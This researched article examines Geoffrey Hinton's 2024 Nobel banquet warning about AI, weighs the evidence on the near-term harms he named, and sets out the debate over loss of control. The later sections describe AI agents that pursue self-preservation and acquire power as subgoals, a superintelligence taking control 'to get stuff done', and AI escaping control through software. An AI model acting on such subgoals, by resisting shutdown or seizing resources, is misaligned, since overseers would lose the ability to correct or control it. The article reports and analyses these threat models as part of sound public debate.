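# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel banquet speech on the dangers of AI and how it was received

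## What did Hinton say at the Nobel banquet, and what led up to it?

On 10 December 2024, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton received a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. At the Nobel banquet in Stockholm later that day, he gave a speech of about 250 words warning about artificial intelligence (AI), the technology his prize-winning work had helped to create. He said that some harms were already happening and others were near. He also described an existential threat, one that could end humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future.

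### Hinton's career and his turn to public warning

Hinton, a British-Canadian born in London in 1947, has spent most of his working life on artificial neural networks, which are computer systems made of simple connected units. They learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. A programmer writes the learning procedure but not the rules the network ends up following. The field had few believers when Hinton joined the University of Toronto in 1987. In the university's article *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, its president recalled the field's reputation as an "unpromising backwater" of AI research.

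A year before that move, he had co-written a paper on back-propagation, a method that traces a network's errors backwards to work out which connections to change. Carrier Management (2023) describes the paper as a milestone in developing the networks behind current AI. Google bought Hinton's company for $44 million in 2013, according to Fortune (2023), and he worked at Google for the next ten years.

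The official account of the Nobel Prize centres on a different invention, the Boltzmann machine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credited Hinton and his co-laureate John Hopfield of Princeton University with "foundational discoveries and inventions" behind machine learning with neural networks. Hopfield's network stores patterns such as images by giving each one a low "energy", a quantity borrowed from the physics of magnets. Given a damaged image, the network adjusts its units one after another to lower the energy until it reaches the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this with Terry Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's. Their Boltzmann machine learns the features that a set of examples share, and can then recognise those features in new data or produce new examples of the same type.

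For decades Hinton believed that superintelligence, AI that surpasses even the most capable people, was 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind because of large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can produce and respond to language, as ChatGPT does. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he was leaving Google so he could speak freely. He said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but "I think they soon may be".

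Hinton took care not to attack his former employer, which he called "very responsible", and he did not want the work to stop. An open letter that March had called for a pause on systems more advanced than ChatGPT at the time. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed it, but Hinton did not. He told the BBC that China would gain a big lead if American developers stopped, and HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic". He had also told the New York Times, however, that developers should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them, which comes close to asking for a pause.

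At the end of the month he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton's is the first signature. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was in Stockholm with Hinton the following year as a laureate in chemistry.

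### What a banquet speech is for

The Nobel Foundation's statutes require each laureate, where possible, to give a lecture on a subject relevant to the prize-winning work no later than six months after 10 December. The statutes contain no rule about the banquet speech, which is a custom. One laureate from each prize category usually speaks for a few minutes on any subject they choose.

*Give science and peace a chance* (Bucchi, Loner and Fattorini, 2019) analysed 218 banquet speeches by science laureates from 1901 to 2018 and found that the dominant theme was praise of science as a profession, with its hard work and sacrifices. Mentions of science's benefit to humanity had declined, and the speeches had become more technical. According to the paper, the speaker is normally the oldest laureate in the category. In 2024 that would have been Hopfield, who was 91.

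Some banquet speakers just try to entertain. Nobel Prize Outreach's *A witty two minutes* (2025) recalls the economist Robert Mundell, who turned his speech into a song in 1999, and the chemist Ada Yonath, who closed hers in 2009 by thanking her driver. The same newsletter calls Hinton's speech "a dark picture".

Earlier laureates had also given warnings at the banquet, though. Bucchi and colleagues quote the physicist Edward Appleton, who told the guests in 1947 that the same scientific knowledge could serve good or evil. A year later, Patrick Blackett listed earlier laureates whose work had made the atomic bomb possible. Unlike Blackett, who was speaking of other people's discoveries, Hinton warned about the field for which the Academy was honouring him.

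### Nobel week, 6 to 10 December

Hinton had already said most of what he told the banquet at greater length that week. In an interview on 6 December, published by Nobel Prize Outreach as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he sorted the risks of AI into two kinds. The short-term risks came mainly from misuse: "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it." He listed lost jobs and a widening gap between rich and poor, fake videos that corrupt elections, cyber-attacks, and the design of new pathogens. He also listed biased decisions, but they worried him less than they worried others, because bias is easier to measure in an AI system than in a person.

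Hinton said the longer-term risk was that AI would take over. He gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people within four to 19 years. A year earlier he had said five to 20 years, and he subtracted the year that had passed. He gave no odds on a takeover, and called people crazy if they were sure that it would or wouldn't happen.

Hinton's most widely reported remark came at a press conference on 7 December, when he said, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), a Canadian Press report carried by CKPG Today, quotes him at greater length and shows that the regret followed from what he had just said, that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected. Dawn instead presented the remark as an allusion to his fears of an AI arms race. But he felt no guilt about the research, he explained,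 because guilt is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, and "in the same circumstances, I would do the same again".

At the same press conference he was pessimistic about regulating lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. "There isn't going to be any regulation there," he said, noting that European AI rules exempt military uses. Hassabis, sitting with him, argued for "fast and nimble regulations" that governments could adapt as the technology changed.

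The lecture on 8 December kept to the science, as the statutes require. Hinton said he was going to do "something very foolish" and explain a complicated technical idea to a general audience without equations. He then described the Boltzmann machine and its later use. Between 2006 and 2011 his students and other groups used these machines to pre-train neural networks, giving the connections useful starting values before the main training. By 2009 two of his students had slightly beaten the best existing methods for recognising fragments of speech sounds, and Google later built on the technique for its Android phones. Researchers no longer use Boltzmann machines for pre-training, but Hinton credited them with convincing the field that deep networks, those with many layers, could work. He and Sejnowski had once been sure they had found out how the brain works, and had expected the prize in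 Physiology or Medicine.

AI's dangers came up again at the award ceremony on the 10th, before Hinton spoke. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reports that Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the board of the Nobel Foundation, cited the atomic bomb as proof that basic research "isn't only for good". She said that only international collaboration could manage the "unimaginable consequences" that genetic technologies and AI might bring. Ellen Moons, chair of the physics committee, then introduced the two laureates and spoke of a "collective responsibility" to use neural networks safely and ethically. She had made much the same point when the committee announced the prize in October. Moons's caution concerned what people do with the technology. In the remarks BetaKit quotes, neither speaker mentioned the possibility that AI might itself take control,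 which Hinton later raised.

### The speech

The banquet takes place in the Blue Hall of Stockholm City Hall with about 1,300 guests, and its theme in 2024 was the power of inspiration. According to the programme, the Nobel Foundation's *The Nobel Prize Banquet 2024* (2024), the laureates spoke near the end, after the dance performances, the dessert parade and a homage from Swedish students, and just before the guests rose to dance in the Golden Hall.

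Hinton's speech, which BetaKit reproduces in full, has three paragraphs of similar length, covering first AI's benefits, then its short-term risks, and finally the longer-term threat. It includes no thanks or other courtesies apart from the formal greeting, and doesn't mention Hopfield or Sejnowski.

Hinton began by noting that the Nobel committees in physics and chemistry had both recognised progress in a new form of AI that year. This AI, he said, "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". An older school of AI research tried to build intelligence from symbols and explicit rules, whereas neural networks learn patterns from experience, more like a person who recognises a face without being able to say how. Hinton predicted that they would give people "highly intelligent and knowledgeable assistants" and raise productivity in almost every industry. If the gains could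 be shared equally, he said, this would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity".

Four days earlier, Hinton had said flatly that the gains from AI are not shared equally, because some people lose their jobs while others get rich. He listed unemployment first among the risks in his interview, but in the speech he did not mention it by name and alluded to it only with the "if" about sharing the benefits.

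In the second paragraph of the speech, Hinton turned to "many short-term risks", starting with three that he described as already happening. He said AI had created "divisive echo-chambers" by feeding people content that makes them indignant. He also said authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and criminals for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Hinton did not distinguish between the very different systems that "AI" covers here, such as software that picks a viewer's next video and software that writes convincing fraudulent emails.

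He also named two dangers for the near future, more cautiously, saying that people "may" use AI for them. One was creating "terrible new viruses", by which he meant biological ones, as in the interview, where he had spoken of designing things like Covid. The other was weapons "that decide by themselves who to kill or maim". He said all these risks, present and future, required "urgent and forceful attention from governments and international organizations". On weapons, he was appealing to the same governments he had described three days earlier as unwilling to regulate themselves.

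In the last paragraph of his speech, Hinton warned of an existential threat that "will arise when we create digital beings that are more intelligent ...". By saying "when", he treated the arrival of such beings as settled, but he added, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." Losing control here means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

Hinton then said there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" create these beings, "our safety will not be the top priority". He named no company and did not describe the evidence. He had been more specific in October, in the telephone interview on Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he said that governments should force big companies to spend far more on safety research, so that firms "like OpenAI" could not treat it as a low priority. His tone had hardened since May 2023,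 when he was praising Google's conduct.

Hinton closed by calling for research on how to prevent the new beings "from wanting to take control". The word "wanting" makes the task one of shaping an AI system's goals, whereas a stronger lock or a quicker off-switch would only restrain it. His final sentence was "They are no longer science fiction." Taken literally, it means that such beings already existed, which Hinton did not believe. He was telling the guests to take the prospect seriously.

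In his speech on 10 December, Hinton did not say how soon he expected any of this or how likely he thought it was, although on 6 December he had given a date range and a probability for smarter-than-human AI. He did not ask for a pause in development, consistent with what he had told the BBC and Reuters in 2023. He also proposed no law to deal with the existential threat, and he explained why in a question-and-answer session that the University of Toronto reported that week. With climate change, he said, scientists first had to agree on the cause and the remedy, and could then press politicians to act. With AI, "we haven't finished the first thing yet".

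## Have the near-term harms he named come about?

Two years after the speech, Hinton's claim about mass surveillance holds up best, and his claim about echo chambers is perhaps half right. His claim about phishing was reasonable, but four days earlier he had supported the same point with a statistic that doesn't hold up when checked. His forecasts about new viruses and autonomous weapons are harder to judge because he said only that AI "may" be used to create them, which is a weak claim.

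### Echo chambers

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear opinions they already share. Hinton's sentence about indignation and division combines two claims, one about what ranking software promotes and one about how this affects society. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

Social media platforms choose and order posts with software that predicts what each user will react to. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. If people react more to posts that anger them, the software will learn to rank those posts higher without an engineer telling it to.

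Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same user followed. The users then judged both sets without knowing which was which. Tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores). The gap was 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling somewhat worse about it. Users rated the political tweets picked by the ranking lower than those in the chronological list.

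This is good evidence, on one platform at one time, for Hinton's claim about indignation, but it fits less well with his claim about echo chambers. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger fell, but so did the number of tweets from the other side. A feed can make people indignant by showing them their opponents' posts. Research on echo chambers has produced conflicting results, partly because researchers define and measure them so differently. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) makes this point and cites an earlier review that found no evidence for the echo-chamber hypothesis.

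Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, ran the most direct test of whether angry content divides people, with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each user's feed that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For a week, it moved such posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. Users who saw less of this material rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. However, the margin of error on the first shift runs from almost nothing to about four degrees, and the changes in anger and sadness that users reported while scrolling had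 disappeared by the final survey.

A longer and larger trial found something similar. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election, using five ranking methods meant to reduce tension. In the pooled results, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the study's main index of polarization was only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers detected no change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for the other side.

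Both of these experiments changed feeds in ways the platforms had not chosen. Experiments that compare a platform's own ranking with a chronological feed have mostly found no effect on hostility. Academics working with Meta found none on Facebook or Instagram during the 2020 election. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made the same comparison on X without the company's help, following 4,965 users for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranking on moved users' views on policy and current events to the right by around a tenth of a standard deviation. Turning it off did not move them back, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through the ranking. Hostility between the parties did not change in either case.

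Twitter's ranking did promote anger, and hostile posts do make people a little more hostile. These studies don't support the much bigger claim that AI has "created" divided camps, but they can't rule it out either, because each one compares individuals on a platform where everyone else, including the people writing the posts, has already adapted to the ranking. For example, if politicians have learned from the ranking to post angrily, a chronological feed is full of their angry posts too.

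### Mass surveillance

Hinton named no country, but the best-documented case of AI surveillance is China, whose network of AI-assisted cameras was already well known by 2024. AI mainly replaces labour. A state can fill its streets with cameras and still lack the officers to watch the footage, but software can search all of it for a face, or read millions of posts for signs of dissent.

*The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the more recent use of large language models. Its researchers examined procurement documents, corporate filings and job advertisements, and tested Chinese models. They concluded that the Chinese authorities were using AI to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it surfaced. A co-author, Nathan Attrill, told reporters that AI lets the party watch "more people, more closely, with less effort",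 according to KION, a Californian broadcaster. The institute receives part of its funding from the Australian and other governments, but the evidence from procurement records is hard to dismiss.

Much of the new work is aimed at prediction. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts police as an incident begins to develop. If the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection. Over the preceding year, state-owned and private Chinese institutions had proposed versions of the same design, in which AI models receive street camera footage, noise sensor data, social media posts and reports from social services.

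Leaks have added some detail about the companies involved. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that claims to have worked for Chinese military and intelligence institutions. Another firm, Geedge Networks, sells a commercial version of China's internet filtering system. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that Geedge is developing tools that combine people's browsing, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk", even if they have never taken any public action. A newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) describes an unsecured Chinese police database that combined facial recognition with personal data to monitor foreigners.

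A patent or a product in development shows what somebody wants to build, and a purchase shows that an agency paid for it. Neither shows that the software can identify future protesters, and vendors have every reason to exaggerate. But Hinton's claim was that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance on a massive scale, which is true of China whether or not the software is accurate. A system that wrongly flags thousands of people as political risks might well harm them more than an accurate one would.

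### Phishing

In his interview of 6 December, Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that phishing attacks had gone up 1,200% in the previous year, "probably largely" because of large language models. He gave no source. The claim probably comes from a press release of 30 October 2023 from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing, which matches his number, period and explanation. SlashNext announced a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, and its chief executive said it was "not a coincidence" that ChatGPT had come out at that time.

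A rise of 1,265% means nearly 14 times as many. SlashNext reported detecting an average of 31,000 attacks a day, but Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that the company did not disclose how many emails it had examined. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from more phishing and how much from, say, more customers or better detection.

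The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes a count of phishing attacks that allows a rough check. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* recorded more than 4.7 million attacks in 2022, and the *4th Quarter 2023* edition recorded almost five million in 2023. That was the worst year on record, but the rise was about 6%.

The comparison over SlashNext's exact period is less clear because APWG has published two totals for attacks in the last quarter of 2022: 1,350,037 in its report for that quarter and 888,585 in the *1st Quarter 2023* edition. The *3rd Quarter 2023* edition lists 999,956 for the third quarter of 2023. Depending on the starting figure, attacks either fell by about a quarter or rose by about an eighth, both far from SlashNext's 1,265%.

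APWG counts phishing websites, and one site can serve any number of emails, so its figures don't strictly refute SlashNext's. But they make a fourteenfold increase across the internet very hard to believe. No such increase has happened since, either. APWG counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, as the *4th Quarter 2025* edition reports. Attacks jumped to 425,808 in June 2026, but the *2nd Quarter 2026* edition notes that April 2023 was higher. The 1,200% figure has nevertheless persisted. The World Economic Forum's *Phishing attacks are up 1,200%. AI is both the cause and solution* repeats it, also without a source.

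Counting attacks may be the wrong way to look for AI's effect. Criminals could already send generic emails by the million, but they couldn't cheaply write a personal one to each victim, a technique called spear phishing. Controlled trials of spear phishing support Hinton's warning.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI tool that researched its targets online and emailed them. The link in its emails was clicked by 54% of recipients, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% of a control group. The results were already public in the month of Hinton's speech, in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The study had only 101 participants across four groups, so a couple of people acting differently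 would change a group's figure by several percentage points.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with 7,741 email addresses at a university and got lower numbers:

| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
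| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

AI gave no advantage in writing generic emails, so fluent prose alone doesn't seem to help the attacker much. Personalisation did help, and AI could do it for about three cents per email. The human expert did far better per email but needed nearly 12 hours to write 100. The AI emails worked least well on people with the most information about them online, because the models tended to paraphrase a rich profile into something vague.

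The university had switched off its spam filter for the test emails, which made all four methods look more effective. But staff had just received a warning and training materials, and the researchers used small, freely available models that run on a single graphics processor. A criminal with a leading model might do better. Neither trial measured how much money was stolen or how often real criminals work this way. The trials do show that the attack Hinton described is cheap and effective, which is a stronger argument than the one he gave.

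### New viruses

Hinton worried in the interview that designing something like Covid would soon be "relatively easy", so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". AI could help such a person by coaching them through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn, or by designing a virus that doesn't exist in nature.

Tests of AI models' knowledge suggest an alarming ability to coach people. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories that researchers learn to solve from experience. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

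Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use language models and half had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core sequence, not a meaningful difference. However, the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the result offers limited reassurance about later models.

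Hinton's forecast about virus design has come true in a benign form. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The researchers were also experts with a well-equipped laboratory, unlike Hinton's lone madman.

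Developers have acted on the coaching risk without waiting for proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with extra safeguards to keep it from helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Such safeguards don't address the risk from models whose weights (the learned strengths of their connections) anyone can download and retrain. Hinton called releasing such models "crazy" in the same interview.

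### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that pick their own targets are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. Neural networks add the ability to recognise a vehicle or a person in a camera image, which makes it feasible for a weapon to decide, in Hinton's words, "who to kill or maim".

Autonomy in weapons has advanced furthest in the war in Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot near the end of an attack, so developers on both sides have added software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that this software raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also found that full autonomy had not yet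 reached the battlefield. A person still chose the target, so most of these drones do not quite meet the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

An army could cross that line with a small change, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it does. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been set up to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. Hinton was, if anything, cautious in placing weapons this close to use in the "near future".

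### Did governments respond?

Before Hinton spoke, governments had already begun giving autonomous weapons the "urgent and forceful attention" he wanted. Eight days before the banquet, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for new consultations on these weapons, with Russia voting against. But the detailed negotiations take place in Geneva among the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons, who work by consensus, so any one military power can block a text. The Geneva group had until 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by the same year. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against the next resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The nonbinding resolution passed by 156 to 5.

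The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law on the list, although legislators passed it before the speech. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses of AI for surveillance, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on a profile of them. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The surveillance bans restrain European authorities, but Hinton was talking about authoritarian governments, which are not going to respond to an appeal to protect people from their own government.

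The US federal government, by contrast, at first loosened its oversight of AI. On 20 January 2025, six weeks after the banquet, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In May he ordered a new policy within 90 days on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone trying to make a virus would have to buy, but the deadline passed without one. California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that makes large developers report serious safety incidents to the state and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models give expert-level help with biological weapons. The law mostly requires disclosure and lets the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

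## Why does Hinton think AI could take control, and why do others disagree?

The threat in the third paragraph of Hinton's speech, unlike the harms in the second, doesn't depend on people using AI badly. Hinton didn't tell the banquet guests why an AI system would take control from people who were trying to keep it. He had given most of his reasoning in the interview four days earlier, and he has given the rest since.

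### From smarter machines to loss of control

Hinton starts from the claim that AI will become more intelligent than people. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that leading researchers argue about when this will happen but hardly at all about whether it will, "unless of course we blow ourselves up". His confidence comes partly from comparing computers with brains, as he did in a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada. Identical copies of a neural network can study different material and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to each other one sentence at a time.

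Hinton disputes the assumption that whoever builds such a system will be able to control it, because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour. He compared the developer's job to that of a parent, who can reward and punish a child but mostly has to set a good example. Developers train chatbots on all the text they can get. Hinton said this includes the diaries of serial killers, which nobody would use to teach a child to read.

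He then looked for cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and could think of only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. The gap in intelligence between them is small, and evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". He concluded only that the outcome is uncertain. In October 2024 he had told a news conference that "no one really knows" whether people will be able to control things more intelligent than themselves, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

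These reasons to doubt that people could stop a more intelligent AI from taking control don't explain why it would try. Nor does Hinton's remark, quoted in Fortune (2024), that such systems "could decide to take over". He gave an explanation at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Smart AI agents, he said in remarks that Futurism's *Mommy Issues* takes from CNN, "will very quickly develop two subgoals": staying alive and getting more control. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, will do better at almost any task if nobody switches it off and it has more money, computers and access. Competence is therefore enough to give it a reason to seek control, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already set out this idea in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*.

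*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Hinton gave the Atlantic in September 2026. A moderately intelligent AI with orders to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Hinton expects that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done", so the danger he has in mind isn't mainly a misunderstanding.

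The comparison with babies and mothers is weak evidence. Hinton's other examples are presumably animals, which evolved with interests of their own, and a system that people train might be quite different. Employers also often control staff who are cleverer than they are, although that gap is much smaller than the one he expects between people and AI. Without the comparison, Hinton's case rests on his claim about subgoals and a great deal of uncertainty. That justifies research on control, which he asked for in Stockholm, but not a prediction that AI will take over.

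### His odds and his dates

Later that month, Hinton estimated a "10% to 20%" chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades, as the Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported on 27 December. When BBC radio's Today programme asked whether he had changed his earlier estimate of one in ten, he began his answer with "Not really", though the headline suggests that he had.

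Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is a judgement, not a calculation from a model or a record of past cases. He has said that his own instinct puts the risk above 50%, and that he lowers it to allow for the views of other researchers who are less worried. He has also given estimates for different events and periods. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he spoke in July 2025 of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that he still gave 10% to 20% for extinction, a narrower event, within 30 years.

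In October 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the figure unscientific, Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports him saying that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison would work nearly as well at 2%, so his case for precaution doesn't depend on the exact number. But people can stay off a bus, and Hinton doesn't think society can or should give up AI.

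His timeline is also a guess, as he said himself. He gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than humans in four to 19 years, which is between late 2028 and late 2043, counting from December 2024. He put most of the remaining chance later, saying it "may be much longer", but thought a slightly earlier date was just possible. He has since sounded more urgent. In April 2025, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025), he said that AI had developed even faster than he expected, and pointed to agents. By October 2026 he was giving people "a couple of years to adapt". These later remarks are consistent with the 2024 range, whose earliest date is still two years away.

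### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, Hinton's fellow Turing laureate, is the best-known sceptic among AI's pioneers. When Hinton gave his odds in December 2024, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and the Guardian contrasted them with LeCun's view that AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". He has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

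One of LeCun's objections is that AI has no evolved drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have this drive because they evolved as social animals competing for survival, and that those who expect AI to crave power are projecting their own nature onto a machine.

That is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but not to the argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on evolved drives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the subgoal argument to LeCun in an online debate the same year, using the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied that the danger was real only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a crude goal and no safeguards. So the two sides disagree more about whether AI's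 makers can and will build safeguards that work than about whether AI has human drives.

His other objection is that today's technology won't lead to AI that can take control. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. Park (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly repeats existing human knowledge. He thinks large language models don't understand the physical world, and that AI needs a new design that can predict what will happen next in its surroundings. He also expects gradual progress across many fields, not the sudden appearance of an all-powerful system. He has a commercial stake in this view through AMI Labs, but he held similar views before he founded it.

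Mathematics and software are a large exception. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the best model could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The tasks were mostly in software, and the length of task that models could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

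Computers can check proofs and run programs, so AI is unusually easy to train in mathematics and programming, and success there doesn't guarantee success in, say, running a factory. LeCun may well be right about the physical world, but his exception for these two fields covers the skills that matter most to Hinton's argument. An AI that escaped control would probably do it through software, and building better AI is also mostly software and mathematics.

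Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that such talk becomes very harmful once it dominates public discussion. His objection could be right even if Hinton's reasoning is sound.

### Do the models understand anything?

In a telephone interview in October 2024, Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that he hoped the award would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He named the linguists who follow Noam Chomsky as the main opponents of this view. They think it is nonsense to say that language models understand, and Hinton replied that neural networks process language far better than anything the Chomsky school has produced.

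Hinton bases his positive case on how language models work. They turn each word into a long list of numbers that stand for features of its meaning, then adjust those numbers until the words in a passage fit together. He believes people understand sentences in much the same way. He was also impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny.

Critics often point to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. This tendency to see a mind behind fluent text is called the ELIZA effect. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract for a talk at MIT, Hinton calls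 this view a "crazy idea".

The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust impressions from conversation, including Hinton's impression of the joke. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked, because the check doesn't rely on anyone's impression. The argument about control doesn't depend on a model having inner understanding either. If a system can plan and act well enough to get around the people in its way, they have lost control of it.

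Hinton has nevertheless gone further, saying of AI models in June 2026, "I believe they're already conscious" (interview with Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). This claim is much more contested than the one about understanding, and his warning does not depend on it.

### What AI agents have done since

In December 2024, the argument about subgoals was mostly theoretical. Since then, developers have seen AI agents do things nobody wanted, first in staged tests and then outside them.

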